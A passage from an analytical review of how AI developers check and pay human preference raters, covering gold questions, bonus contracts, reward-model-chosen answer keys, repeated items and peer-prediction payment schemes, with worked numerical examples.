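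The training and wording groups were small, and some of the significance tests treated every choice as independent. Assuming the same correlation of 0.05, the 10-point effect of rewording the question would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. The 22-point effect of training on points so far would still be clear.

Exclusions are another weakness. The researchers discarded and replaced people who misunderstood the game or failed an attention check, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment. In the training experiment, they discarded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on better decisions. The people who remained in the two groups may not be comparable, despite random assignment.

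An algorithm that learns a reward from people's choices has to assume how they turn their goals into choices, and it learns the wrong reward if they use a different rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to influence people to follow the assumed rule. This usually led to better learned rewards, although training people to choose by the points scored so far led to worse ones in the original game.

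Conformity is useful here because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring and only wanted them to apply it predictably. By the same logic, conformity suits raters who apply the designers' judgment, but not those whom Coyne describes as independent evidence.

### Before and after a grader update

Many developers have only records from before and after a change. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used such records to study ten licensed therapists who audit clinicians' notes against a 13-item list. From August 2025, the auditors saw a language model's verdict on each item before giving their own. The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. A developer who looked only at the average could miss these shifts in opposite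 directions.

The records contain about 161,000 item ratings, but only ten people made them, and no comparison group kept working without the model. Independent experts also didn't judge which verdicts were right, so the records don't show why auditors passed more notes on trauma history after the change. The model may have helped them find passages they used to miss, or they may have begun deferring to it. Experts could check this by reviewing a random sample of notes without seeing the model's verdicts.

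Ratings can also jump when no grader has changed. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies antithesis in papers on language processing. Two annotators marked the examples they found annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. A developer who had updated a grader between those days might have blamed the update for the jump.

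The developer can guard against this by staggering the update, moving groups of raters to the new grader in random order over several weeks and using the groups still waiting as a comparison. An update is most informative when it reverses one of the grader's preferences, say from long answers to short ones, because raters who adapt their ratings to the grader should then reverse too.

### Asking the same person twice

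The antithesis study also included 80 hidden repeats for each annotator. One annotator kept the same label on 61 of them and the other on 67. The few changes involving "annoying" don't suggest steady pressure in one direction. One annotator changed to that label three times and away from it four times, and the other changed to it twice and never away.

A developer could look for such pressure from a grader by showing a rater each pair twice, once in a graded task and once in an ungraded one, in random order. Suppose the rater gives different answers on 15 of 80 pairs, and on 12 of those the graded answer is closer to the grader's preference. If the changes were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That would be suggestive for one rater, but among 100 raters, three or four would show a split this uneven by chance.

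Inconsistency by itself is common among raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets in *Position*. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, another gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference and construct one when asked.

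In PluriHarms, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. In a simulation that took the majority view of five annotators at a time, 17 prompts changed label when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many would have changed with a randomly chosen half, so annotators may have been so evenly split on some of these prompts that any change of annotators would flip the label.

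The filter also measures consistency across different prompts on the same theme, rather than across repeats of the same question. It compares how much an annotator's scores vary within a theme with how much they vary overall. A careful annotator who distinguishes mild prompts from serious ones within a theme could therefore look inconsistent.

None of this shows that annotators were being strategic, because Ghafouri and colleagues didn't study whether anyone gained by giving a particular answer. Strategic raters may be more consistent than honest ones. An honest rater who picks the longer answer in a close pair 60% of the time will make the same choice on a second viewing only 52% of the time, while a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent. If consistency rises after a grader is introduced, raters may have become more careful or found a shortcut.

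For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. That is enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank annotators precisely. With 20 repeats, the 95% interval for an annotator who gives the same answer both times on 80% of them runs from about 62% to 98%.

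### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

A chatbot company can't easily put the same question to its users twice. *Users as Annotators* proposes taking the two responses from models of different quality and counting how often each user prefers the stronger one. If fully attentive users do so with probability $\mu$, the paper assumes that a user with attentiveness $\eta$ does so with probability

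$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

Attentiveness ($\eta$) runs from 0, for someone who picks at random, to 1. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%. The estimate of $\eta$ is then 0.12/0.24, or 0.5, with a standard error of almost 0.3. The check can roughly sort a large group of users, but it gives little information about any one of them.

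The company also has to get $\mu$ from another source. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if $\mu$ is 0.6, or only 20% attentive, if $\mu$ is 1. *Users as Annotators* suggests estimating $\mu$ by having experts judge a few dozen comparisons. The main analysis uses one value of $\mu$ for everyone, so an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style will look careless.

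The paper tests the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each, keeping the labels of the 80% who seemed most attentive. When $\mu$ was 0.74, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version from 60% to 64%. With two equally good models, filtering made no difference. A reward model supplied the attentive users' choices, so the simulation shows that the method can find users who agree with that reward model, but doesn't test whether it finds people who read carefully.

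The simulated users were either careful or random, and none tried to beat the check. A real user could beat it by learning to recognise the stronger model. If that model's responses have more headings, for example, someone who reads neither response might pick it 90% of the time and look more attentive than an honest user, who picks it 74% of the time. A rate that high would be suspicious, because fewer than 1% of fully attentive users would reach it in 50 comparisons. But a user who deliberately picks the stronger model only three-quarters of the time would not be noticed.

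The developer can make the models harder to recognise by giving their responses the same layout and often changing which two models are compared. It can also include comparisons in which experts preferred the weaker model's response. Raters who read carefully will often choose that response, while those who recognise the stronger model by its headings will keep choosing that model's response.

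## Paying raters by questions with known answers

The usual contract pays every rater a base amount, plus a bonus for doing well on gold questions hidden among the ordinary ones. The developer can't see how carefully anyone reads, but a rater who can't tell which questions are gold has to read all of them carefully to be sure of the bonus. This only works with paid raters the developer can identify. *Users as Annotators* calls gold questions and contracts infeasible for a chatbot's anonymous users.

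### A bonus for 16 out of 20

Say a batch contains 200 ordinary comparisons and 20 gold questions, and the bonus goes to anyone who gets at least 16 of the 20 right. A rater who is right with probability $p$ on each question passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=16}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

This is 0.957 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.006 for someone who guesses, so the test separates the two well. But raters can also choose a level of effort in between. Let effort $e$ run from 0 to 1 and accuracy be $0.5 + 0.4e$. The bonus is $6, and effort costs the rater $4e^2$ dollars in time and concentration, so the cost rises faster as effort increases.

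| Effort | Accuracy | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.6% | $0.04 | $0.00 | $0.04 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 5.1% | $0.31 | $0.25 | $0.06 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 23.8% | $1.43 | $1.00 | $0.43 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 63.0% | $3.78 | $2.25 | $1.53 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 86.3% | $5.18 | $3.24 | $1.94 |
| 1 | 90% | 95.7% | $5.74 | $4.00 | $1.74 |

She stops increasing her effort at about 0.9. Going on to full effort would add 57 cents to her expected bonus but cost her another 76 cents.

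The rater hardly tries when the bonus is below about $3.60, but just above that her effort jumps to more than three-quarters of the maximum. The first quarter of her effort raises her chance of passing by less than five percentage points, so trying isn't worthwhile for her unless she does enough to get close to the pass mark. A developer who halves the bonus to save money may therefore get almost no effort for the half it still pays.

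### Why raters drift towards the pass mark

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by Liu, Cai and colleagues, studies this contract with a principal-agent model, economists' standard way to describe paying someone whose effort is hidden. The company (the principal) announces the contract, and the rater (the agent) then chooses how hard to work. The company estimates that effort from the rater's answers to $n$ gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The company does worse than in an ideal benchmark where it could see and dictate effort, because careful raters sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, and raters who dislike risk want higher pay to accept it.

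For a rater whose accuracy never changes, adding gold questions reduces the bad luck exponentially. But a strategic rater adapts to the more reliable test. If it rarely fails anyone slightly above the pass mark, she only needs to be slightly above it. In the table, the pass mark stays at 80% while the batch, the bonus and the cost of effort scale up together.

| Gold questions | Accuracy the strategic rater chooses | Her chance of failing | Chance of failing if always 90% accurate |
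|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.2% | 13% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 85.6% | 4.7% | 0.08% |
| 500 | 83.4% | 1.9% | Under one in a billion |

The paper proves that the risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. The argument has four steps:

1. A little more accuracy pays off only if the rater would otherwise have just missed the mark. The value of extra accuracy therefore follows a bell curve centred on the pass mark, whose peak grows like $\sqrt n$ and whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.
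2. She keeps improving until this value has fallen to the cost of a little more effort, which doesn't depend on $n$.
3. As the peak keeps growing, she has to go further down the side of the curve to reach that fixed level. She ends up about $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors above the mark.
4. Her chance of failing is the area under the curve beyond that point, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$.

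In this example the constant of proportionality is close to 1, so the formula gives 13%, 4.7% and 1.8%. Halving the risk from its level at 100 questions would take about 320 questions. The company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks at the same rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues also show that no other pass-or-fail rule that gets the same effort can do better in the worst case.

### Paying for every correct gold answer

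The developer can instead pay a fixed amount for each correct gold answer. In the example, 90 cents per correct answer gets the same effort of 0.9. If the developer also lowers the base pay by $10.30, the rater's average total pay stays the same, but its standard deviation falls from $2.07 to $1.40. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues prove that under this kind of contract the developer's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and that no contract can shrink it faster. If raters didn't mind risk, there would be no loss even with one gold question.

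The bonus has the advantage that the developer can roughly predict accuracy from the pass mark, because raters who try at all will end up just above it. With payment per answer, a developer that misjudges how much raters need to be paid for their effort may get much lower or higher accuracy than it planned for.

Moving money from base pay into bonuses can also go wrong. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around faces in photographs. They scored each box from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one. Workers on fixed pay averaged 73.7. Another group, who were guaranteed 4 cents per photograph and got a bonus of 4 cents for each correctly marked face, averaged only 59.5, although the rate per face was about the same. The researchers suspected that people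 were unwilling to do extra work without a guarantee of payment, whereas the theory assumes that everyone believes the bonus will arrive.

### The experiment on Prolific

The *Golden Questions* paper also reports an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, judging which of two answers was safer, and two of the nine were gold questions. Everyone got £1, and those who answered both gold questions correctly got another 50p. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary-looking comparisons on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which answer to select to get the bonus.

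| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other questions: passed both gold | Accuracy on other questions: failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The paper concludes that ordinary-looking gold questions better identify careful raters. This is plausible, since anyone who reads an instruction can obey it without comparing the answers. But the evidence is weak. Each person answered only seven other questions, so even with the most favourable split between passes and failures, the 4-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of about 5 points.

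The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because both groups were offered it. Testing that would require a third group paid a flat £1.50. The people who passed may have been more careful to begin with. The bonus was also a weak incentive. Someone guessing would get both questions right 25% of the time, and someone with 90% accuracy would do so 81% of the time, so being careful raised the expected bonus by only 28p. The paper itself recommends using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions.

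The seven other questions were easy too. The researchers kept only comparisons where a reward model gave the answer preferred in the original dataset more than a 90% chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about raters who have good reason to disagree with a reward model.

### When the reward model is confidently wrong

Gold questions about preferences have to be clear-cut. If 60% of people prefer answer A, two attentive people will agree only 52% of the time, barely more often than two people who guess. If 95% prefer A, they will agree about 90% of the time. To look for clear cases, the *Golden Questions* method runs a reward model over the whole dataset and takes the comparisons where the predicted preference is furthest from 50%.

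On most of the six datasets the paper tested, more than 90% of the reward model's most confident tenth of predictions matched the recorded labels. Two other reward models gave similar results. Other papers also support trusting confident predictions more. *CAMEL* (2026) found that its model's errors were mostly low-confidence decisions. *WildReward* (2026) reached 87% accuracy by keeping only the half of its predictions with the widest margins.

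Agreement was easy to reach on some of these datasets, however. For one dataset, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. In another, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had supplied the ratings, so the agreement was between two models. Even at 90% agreement, up to one answer in ten conflicts with the record.

In a set of 20, that could mean two wrong answers in the key. A rater who gives the better answer 90% of the time would match those wrong answers only 10% of the time. Her chance of reaching 16 would fall from 96% to 77%, which costs her $1.14 of expected bonus. Someone who has learned to predict the reward model with 90% accuracy would still pass 96% of the time. Paying per answer wouldn't protect the honest rater either, because she would lose $1.44 on average.

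The model may also be confident where people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recovered the individual judgments behind two datasets and found serious disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous request. The researchers then trained a reward model on the majority's choices. In the first dataset, it gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.786 where people agreed, 0.798 where they disagreed and 0.820 where each response had people who strongly preferred it. In the second, its confidence was slightly lower on disputed pairs (0.722, compared with 0.751). These averages, taken over a few hundred pairs, show that a model's confidence is not a reliable sign of agreement among people, though a 99.99% cutoff might exclude most disputed pairs.

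Even when every answer in the key is right, choosing the most certain comparisons as gold questions also makes them easier than the rest of the work, which they should resemble. A rater who works this out can skim each pair, answer the obvious ones properly and click at random on the close ones, since those are unlikely to be gold. The bonus then gives that rater no reason to put effort into the comparisons where human judgment is most useful.

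### Reviewing the key

The *Golden Questions* paper suggests having experts filter the reward model's candidates. The experts should answer without seeing the model's choice, or they may defer to it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that even trained annotators regularly found pairs too ambiguous or subjective to decide with confidence, and that some prompts required a specialist. The developer should drop such pairs, however certain the model is. If the experts all reject the model's answer, the developer can correct the answer key and keep the question, which raters then can't pass by imitating the model.

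A reward model can help find disputed pairs if it learns from individual judgments instead of majority votes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict a range of opinions about each response instead of a single score. Given a random disputed pair and a random agreed one, it was 16 percentage points more likely than a standard reward model to rank the disputed pair as more contentious.

Once the project is running, the raters' answers can expose mistakes in the key. If 30 raters who score 90% on the other gold questions answer a new one, about three should miss it. The chance of 12 or more missing it is about 1 in 65,000, so if that happens, the developer should stop using the question, ask an expert to check it and recalculate the bonuses it affected. This works only while raters still give their own opinions. If they have learned to match the model, they will repeat its mistake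 and the question will look fine.

Raters also need a way to appeal. They could explain their answer in a sentence, and a reviewer could judge the pair without knowing the answer key or the rater's answer. If raters are there to apply the designers' judgment, an appeal only has to establish what the designers think. In a passage Coyne quotes, OpenAI's researchers describe answering raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. If raters are there to supply independent evidence, a well-argued disagreement is useful data, and the developer should both pay for the judgment and keep it.

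Lowering the pass mark makes honest raters more likely to pass, but it also lets strategic raters be less accurate. With two wrong answers in the key and a pass mark of 14, the rater from the earlier example passes 98% of the time, while a guesser's chance of passing rises only to 6%. If the key is correct, a strategic rater would now aim for 78% accuracy instead of 86%.

### Checking raters against themselves

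A developer can avoid the key altogether by giving raters some comparisons twice and paying for consistency. Liu and colleagues propose this in *How Humans Help LLMs*. If a rater pays full attention to a share $\eta$ of comparisons and guesses on the rest, and $\delta/2$ is the chance that she contradicts herself even when attentive, her two answers match with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

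For a rater who is attentive 90% of the time, with $\delta = 0.02$, this is 94%. It doesn't matter whether other people share her tastes.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many of a rater's answers an expert would have to check to tell reliably whether the rater was attentive enough. On three of four datasets, the expert would have to check between 100 and 500 answers per rater, even under assumptions that favoured the expert. If each rater produces 1,000 judgments a week, that is a tenth to a half of a week's work, and the developer might as well hire the experts to do the rating. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

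These comparisons come from applying a model of raters to real preference data; Liu and colleagues did not pay anyone under the scheme. With $\delta$ at 0.02, an attentive rater contradicts herself on only 1% of repeats, which looks optimistic given how often the annotators in PRISM and PluriHarms contradicted themselves. More importantly, the model leaves out raters who follow a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. These raters would collect every bonus, so the developer still needs some gold questions where the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer.

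### When an AI assistant knows the answers too

Many projects show raters an AI's suggestion and ask them to correct it. As the AI improves, questions with known answers become less useful for checking raters, because a rater who accepts every suggestion will pass. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that every payment rule based only on whether answers are correct has this problem.

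For example, suppose an assistant is wrong 2% of the time and the developer pays $1 for each correct answer. A rater who accepts every suggestion earns an average of 98 cents per answer, and one who checks perfectly earns $1. If a careful check takes 10 cents' worth of her time, she will check only if the payment is at least $5. If the assistant's error rate falls to 1%, the payment has to be $10. Yin and colleagues show that with such simple payments, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least in inverse proportion to the error rate. More elaborate payment rules may slow the growth, but the cost still has no upper limit.

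Their solution is to make the assistant give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pay raters a bonus for correcting it. If the developer does this on 5% of tasks with a $3 bonus, careful checking earns a rater an average of 15 cents a task, however accurate the assistant normally is. The planted errors have to look like the assistant's real ones, or raters will recognize them as planted. The developer can also reuse real mistakes people caught in the past, if it has enough. If it doesn't control the assistant, it can add tasks the assistant is known to get wrong, though this may distort the mix of tasks in the data.

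When raters might use chatbots, the best gold questions are those that experts agree on and AI gets wrong. Choosing questions by a reward model's certainty does almost the opposite. A comparison on which a reward model is 99.99% certain is probably easy for a chatbot as well, so a rater who pastes every comparison into a chatbot would get the bonus.

### Gold questions that raters recognise

Raters who can recognise gold questions will put their effort into those. In the example, a rater could answer the 20 gold questions carefully, click through the other 200, and earn the bonus just as reliably for about a tenth of the work. The developer would see excellent scores even though most of the data was random.

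Gold questions are easiest to spot when a project keeps reusing a small pool of them. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn that workers flag repeated gold questions, citing a 2018 study by Checco, Bates and Demartini of how workers can attack such checks. Suppose each rater gets 200 of a project's 10,000 ordinary comparisons and 20 gold questions from a pool of 40. Two raters who compare notes will find about 4 ordinary comparisons and 10 gold questions in common, so 71% of the questions they share are gold. If the pool contains 1,000 questions, they will share only 0.4 gold questions on average, and 9% of shared questions will be gold, the same proportion as in each rater's batch. The pool has to be large enough that each gold question appears about as often as an ordinary one.

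A developer can also reveal the gold questions on purpose, once the rater has answered them. In Hettiachchi and colleagues' study of face-marking, this was the only common method tested that beat fixed pay. About one photograph in five was gold. After submitting one, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own and a list of what they had missed. The average score rose from 73.7 to 75.5. Quality declined over time when the researchers tested workers only at the start, but held steady when they tested them regularly. Scores did not differ significantly between workers offered a bonus for accuracy (74.7) and workers warned that they might lose future work (75.5).

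An improved version reached 79.3. It tested workers often at first and less often later, gave them another gold photograph whenever they failed one, and showed their current accuracy at the top of the screen. It paid tiered bonuses and blocked people who failed three times in a row and had a low average. The researchers changed all of this at once, so it isn't clear which part helped. Blocking weak workers would have raised the average even if nobody improved.

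Showing workers which questions are gold also lets them report mistakes in the answer key. But outlining a face has a correct answer, while a preference question may not have one. If the gold questions were chosen using a reward model, showing raters the expected answers would teach them which responses the model scores highly. That may be acceptable when the aim is to apply the designers' standards consistently. If the developer wants raters' own opinions, it should reveal answers only for things people can check, such as factual errors and broken instructions.

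Raters can also tell each other about any question revealed this way. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that third-party plug-ins may let other workers detect a gold question before they answer it. The developer therefore has to retire each question soon after revealing it, and budget for writing and reviewing replacements.

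## Paying raters by comparison with other raters

Many questions about preferences have no answer key, so they can't be used as gold questions. *Peer prediction* works without a key by paying each rater according to a statistical comparison with other raters' reports. In the simplest version, two raters judge the same pair of answers, and both earn a point if they choose the same one.

This version can penalize honest raters. Suppose raters compare a longer answer with a shorter one in every task. The table shows how often two careful raters honestly prefer each.

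| | Second rater prefers longer | Second rater prefers shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater prefers longer | 72% | 10% | 82% |
| First rater prefers shorter | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

If both raters report honestly, they agree 80% of the time. If the first rater says "longer" every time without reading anything, she agrees with the second 82% of the time. If both do this, they always agree.

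Even a rater who has read both answers has a reason to lie if she prefers the shorter one. The chance that the second rater also prefers it is 8 in 18, or 44%, so the first rater is more likely to earn the point by saying "longer". Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that paying for agreement rewards honesty if opinions are *self-dominating*, meaning that, whatever a rater thinks, another rater is more likely to think the same than to hold any other particular view. Here that is true only of raters who prefer the longer answer.

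### Subtracting agreement on different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. With two raters and three tasks, the method works like this:

1. Both raters judge task A. The first also judges task B, and the second also judges task C.
2. Each rater gains a point if their reports on A match.
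3. Each loses a point if the first rater's report on B matches the second's report on C.

B and C are different tasks, so the two reports on them match only as often as the raters' general habits would produce. The raters must not know which task is used for which purpose, or whose reports the developer will compare with theirs.

Honest reports on different tasks match 0.82² + 0.18², or 70.5%, of the time. Honest raters therefore score 0.80 − 0.705, or about 0.095, per task. A rater who always says "longer" matches an honest one 82% of the time on both the same task and different tasks, so she scores 0. If everyone always says "longer", they all score 1 − 1, which is also 0.

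An average of 0.095 points a task is a weak incentive. To make careful reading worth 20 cents a task, the developer has to pay $2.10 a point, and raters will gain or lose $2.10 on single tasks largely by luck. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding a constant so that nobody owes money. Luck matters less over a batch. If the developer uses all the other tasks to estimate chance agreement, an honest rater's average over 100 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04.

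The score is low because the longer answer is better on so many of the tasks. If it were better on only half of them and raters were just as accurate, they would still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and the score would rise to 0.30. A developer can therefore triple the incentive to read by choosing a balanced mix of pairs.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works hard and reports honestly, each rater does best by doing the same, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. They also prove that this becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of including a trustworthy rater who is more accurate than a coin toss. The developer doesn't need to know who that rater is. The proofs assume that each task has a right answer, even though nobody can check it, so they fit questions about whether an answer contains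 an error better than questions about which tone people prefer.

### What the developer has to know

The term "peer prediction" comes from a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. Their method turns each report into a forecast of what another rater will say, then pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Using the table above, "longer" becomes an 88% forecast that the other rater will say "longer", and "shorter" becomes a 56% forecast. If the penalty is the squared error of the forecast, a rater who prefers the shorter answer expects a penalty of 0.25 if she says so and 0.35 if she lies, so she does better by telling the truth even though most of her peers will disagree with her.

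The method has two weaknesses. The developer has to know the table before the project starts, and raters still earn the most by agreeing blindly. If everyone always says "longer", the penalty is only 0.015, compared with an average of 0.13 when everyone is honest.

Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether people find such strategies. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites two 2014 studies, one as compelling evidence that the problem is real and another in which it did not appear. The paper notes that the second study offered people many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on one.

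Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the table. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than raters predicted. For example, if raters predict on average that 20% will choose the shorter answer and 30% do, those who chose it gain. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) describes it as the first method for a single question that works without advance knowledge of how opinions are related.

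Under Prelec's method, honesty is the equilibrium that pays raters most, but only when many raters answer every question, which is expensive. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a later version works with small groups but pays the maximum for blind agreement. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that projects will adopt methods that ask raters for predictions, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

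Dasgupta and Ghosh's method needs only the raters' own answers, but it was designed for questions with two options. With more options, raters can gain by merging some of them. Suppose two raters grade answers as poor, good or excellent, and their honest grades coincide this often:

| | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Good | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Excellent | 5% | 10% | 15% |

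Honest raters give the same grade 60% of the time when they grade the same task and 34% of the time when they grade different tasks, for a score of 0.26. If both report "good" whenever they think an answer is good or excellent, these rates rise to 80% and 52%, and the score rises to 0.28. Merging the two grades raises the score because one rater's "good" coincides with the other's "excellent" on 10% of shared tasks, slightly more than the 9% expected by chance.

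Shnayder and colleagues' *correlated agreement* solves this by counting two reports as a match if their answers occur together more often than chance would predict. "Good" and "excellent" now match, so honest raters also score 0.28. No strategy pays more than honesty, and blind answers still score 0.

Raters who merge "good" and "excellent" still earn just as much as honest raters. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) restates the condition under which honesty is strictly best, that no two answers match exactly the same set of answers. "Good" and "excellent" fail this condition because each matches only itself and the other. On a five-point scale where each grade matches only itself and its neighbours, every grade matches a different set, so raters have a reason to tell them all apart.

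The simpler method requires that no two different answers occur together more often than chance, and grading scales often fail this condition. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses had given one another. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none with more.

Correlated agreement requires the developer to know only which answers tend to occur together, not how often, and the developer can learn this from enough reports. But the method assumes that the tasks are interchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes one from another before raters look at them.

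### Using two related comparisons

Comparisons between the same few answers are distinct but related. If most raters prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship to decide how much to pay raters who each judge a single pair.

Suppose a rater compares A with B. The developer takes a third answer, C, and finds one peer who compared C with B and another who compared C with A. If A really is better than B, then C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Let $s_1$ be 1 if the rater prefers A to B, $s_2$ be 1 if the first peer prefers C to B, and $s_3$ be 1 if the second peer prefers C to A, with −1 for the opposite choice in each case. The *bonus-penalty payment* is

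$$s_1s_2 - s_1s_3$$

| First peer | Second peer | Payment for choosing A | Payment for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | +2 | −2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | +2 |

In the first row, the peers' choices imply the order A, C, B, so the rater gains by choosing A. If she chooses B, the three choices form a circle, with B over A, A over C and C over B, and she loses. In the two middle rows, the peers' choices fit either answer, so her payment doesn't depend on her answer.

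The method relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property. If it gives 70% for A over B and 70% for B over C, it gives 84% for A over C. With those figures, an honest rater who gets a random pair from the three earns 0.26 on average, one who clicks at random earns 0, and one who reverses every choice loses 0.26.

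A weaker form of transitivity isn't enough. Chen, Feng and Yu give an example in which 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. Honest raters would then lose 0.21 on average, and each could gain 0.21 by reversing her choices. Preferences like these might arise if A and B are similar enough to compare easily, and so are B and C, but A and C differ in so many ways that raters struggle to decide.

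When strong transitivity holds, honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays them more. If everyone reverses every choice, they all earn the same as if they were honest. Raters who coordinate on different strategies might earn more, although Chen, Feng and Yu think this is unlikely to happen by itself. The developer also has to collect the related comparisons, which may mean collecting up to six times as many pairs as it originally wanted.

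### Paying for agreement on rankings

Some projects, such as Ouyang and colleagues', ask raters for rankings instead of single choices. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying raters for agreement by comparing their rankings pair by pair.

The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. If $r_n$ is a rater's ranking of $M$ responses and $d_\tau$ is the distance, her score is

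$$U_n=\sum_{n'\neq n}\left(\binom{M}{2}-2\,d_\tau(r_n,r_{n'})\right)$$

where the sum runs over the other raters. This is the number of pairs on which she agrees with each of them, minus the number on which she disagrees. For instance, four responses make six pairs. If one rater's order is A, B, C, D and another's is A, C, B, D, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so each gets 4 points from the other.

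Paying for agreement is safe here because the mechanism assumes that raters, before reading the responses, have no reason to expect any particular one to rank above another. It also assumes that each rater then sees a noisy version of one true order and is more likely to see any two responses in the correct order than in reverse. So if a rater prefers A to B, A is probably better, and each of her peers will probably prefer it too.

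The first assumption fails in the table of longer and shorter answers. Raters know in advance that the longer answer usually wins, so a rater who prefers the shorter answer expects only 44% of her peers to agree. With the balanced mix of tasks, she would expect 80% to agree, so she could safely report what she thinks.

The new mechanism also handles slight preferences, which cause problems for older mechanisms. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, a rater's expected payment is the chance that a peer gives the same answer, minus that answer's overall share. Suppose a rater slightly prefers the shorter response but thinks that only 15% of raters will agree, and "shorter" makes up 18% of answers overall. She expects to earn 0.15 − 0.18 = −0.03 for saying "shorter" and 0.85 − 0.82 = +0.03 for saying "longer", so she does better by misreporting her preference. Chen and colleagues prove that under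 their assumptions, a rater paid by the new mechanism should report even her slightest preferences honestly, whatever else she has noticed about the responses.

Raters could still all earn the maximum by reporting the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the responses appear on the screen. Shuffling the responses separately for each rater, and perhaps rephrasing them, is meant to prevent this. Chen and colleagues prove that if raters have no common way to label the responses, they earn more by reporting honestly than by any other strategy they could all adopt, except reversing every ranking, which earns them the same amount.

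However, shuffling doesn't hide which response is longest. In the original table, the Kendall tau score is 0.60 for honest raters and 0.64 for a rater who always picks the longer one. The bonus-penalty payment has the same weakness. If all raters always choose the longer answer, they earn 0.67 each, compared with 0.26 for honest raters in the Bradley-Terry example. Any signal that raters share and can get with little effort, such as a chatbot's answer, would work as well as length. A developer can remove the length signal by giving raters responses of similar length, but it has to identify any other signal before it can remove it.

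Chen and colleagues show that their assumption about noise is also hard to drop. If a rater sometimes misjudges both responses so badly that the order she sees is more likely wrong than right, then in some cases no fixed rule of this general kind makes honesty her best choice.

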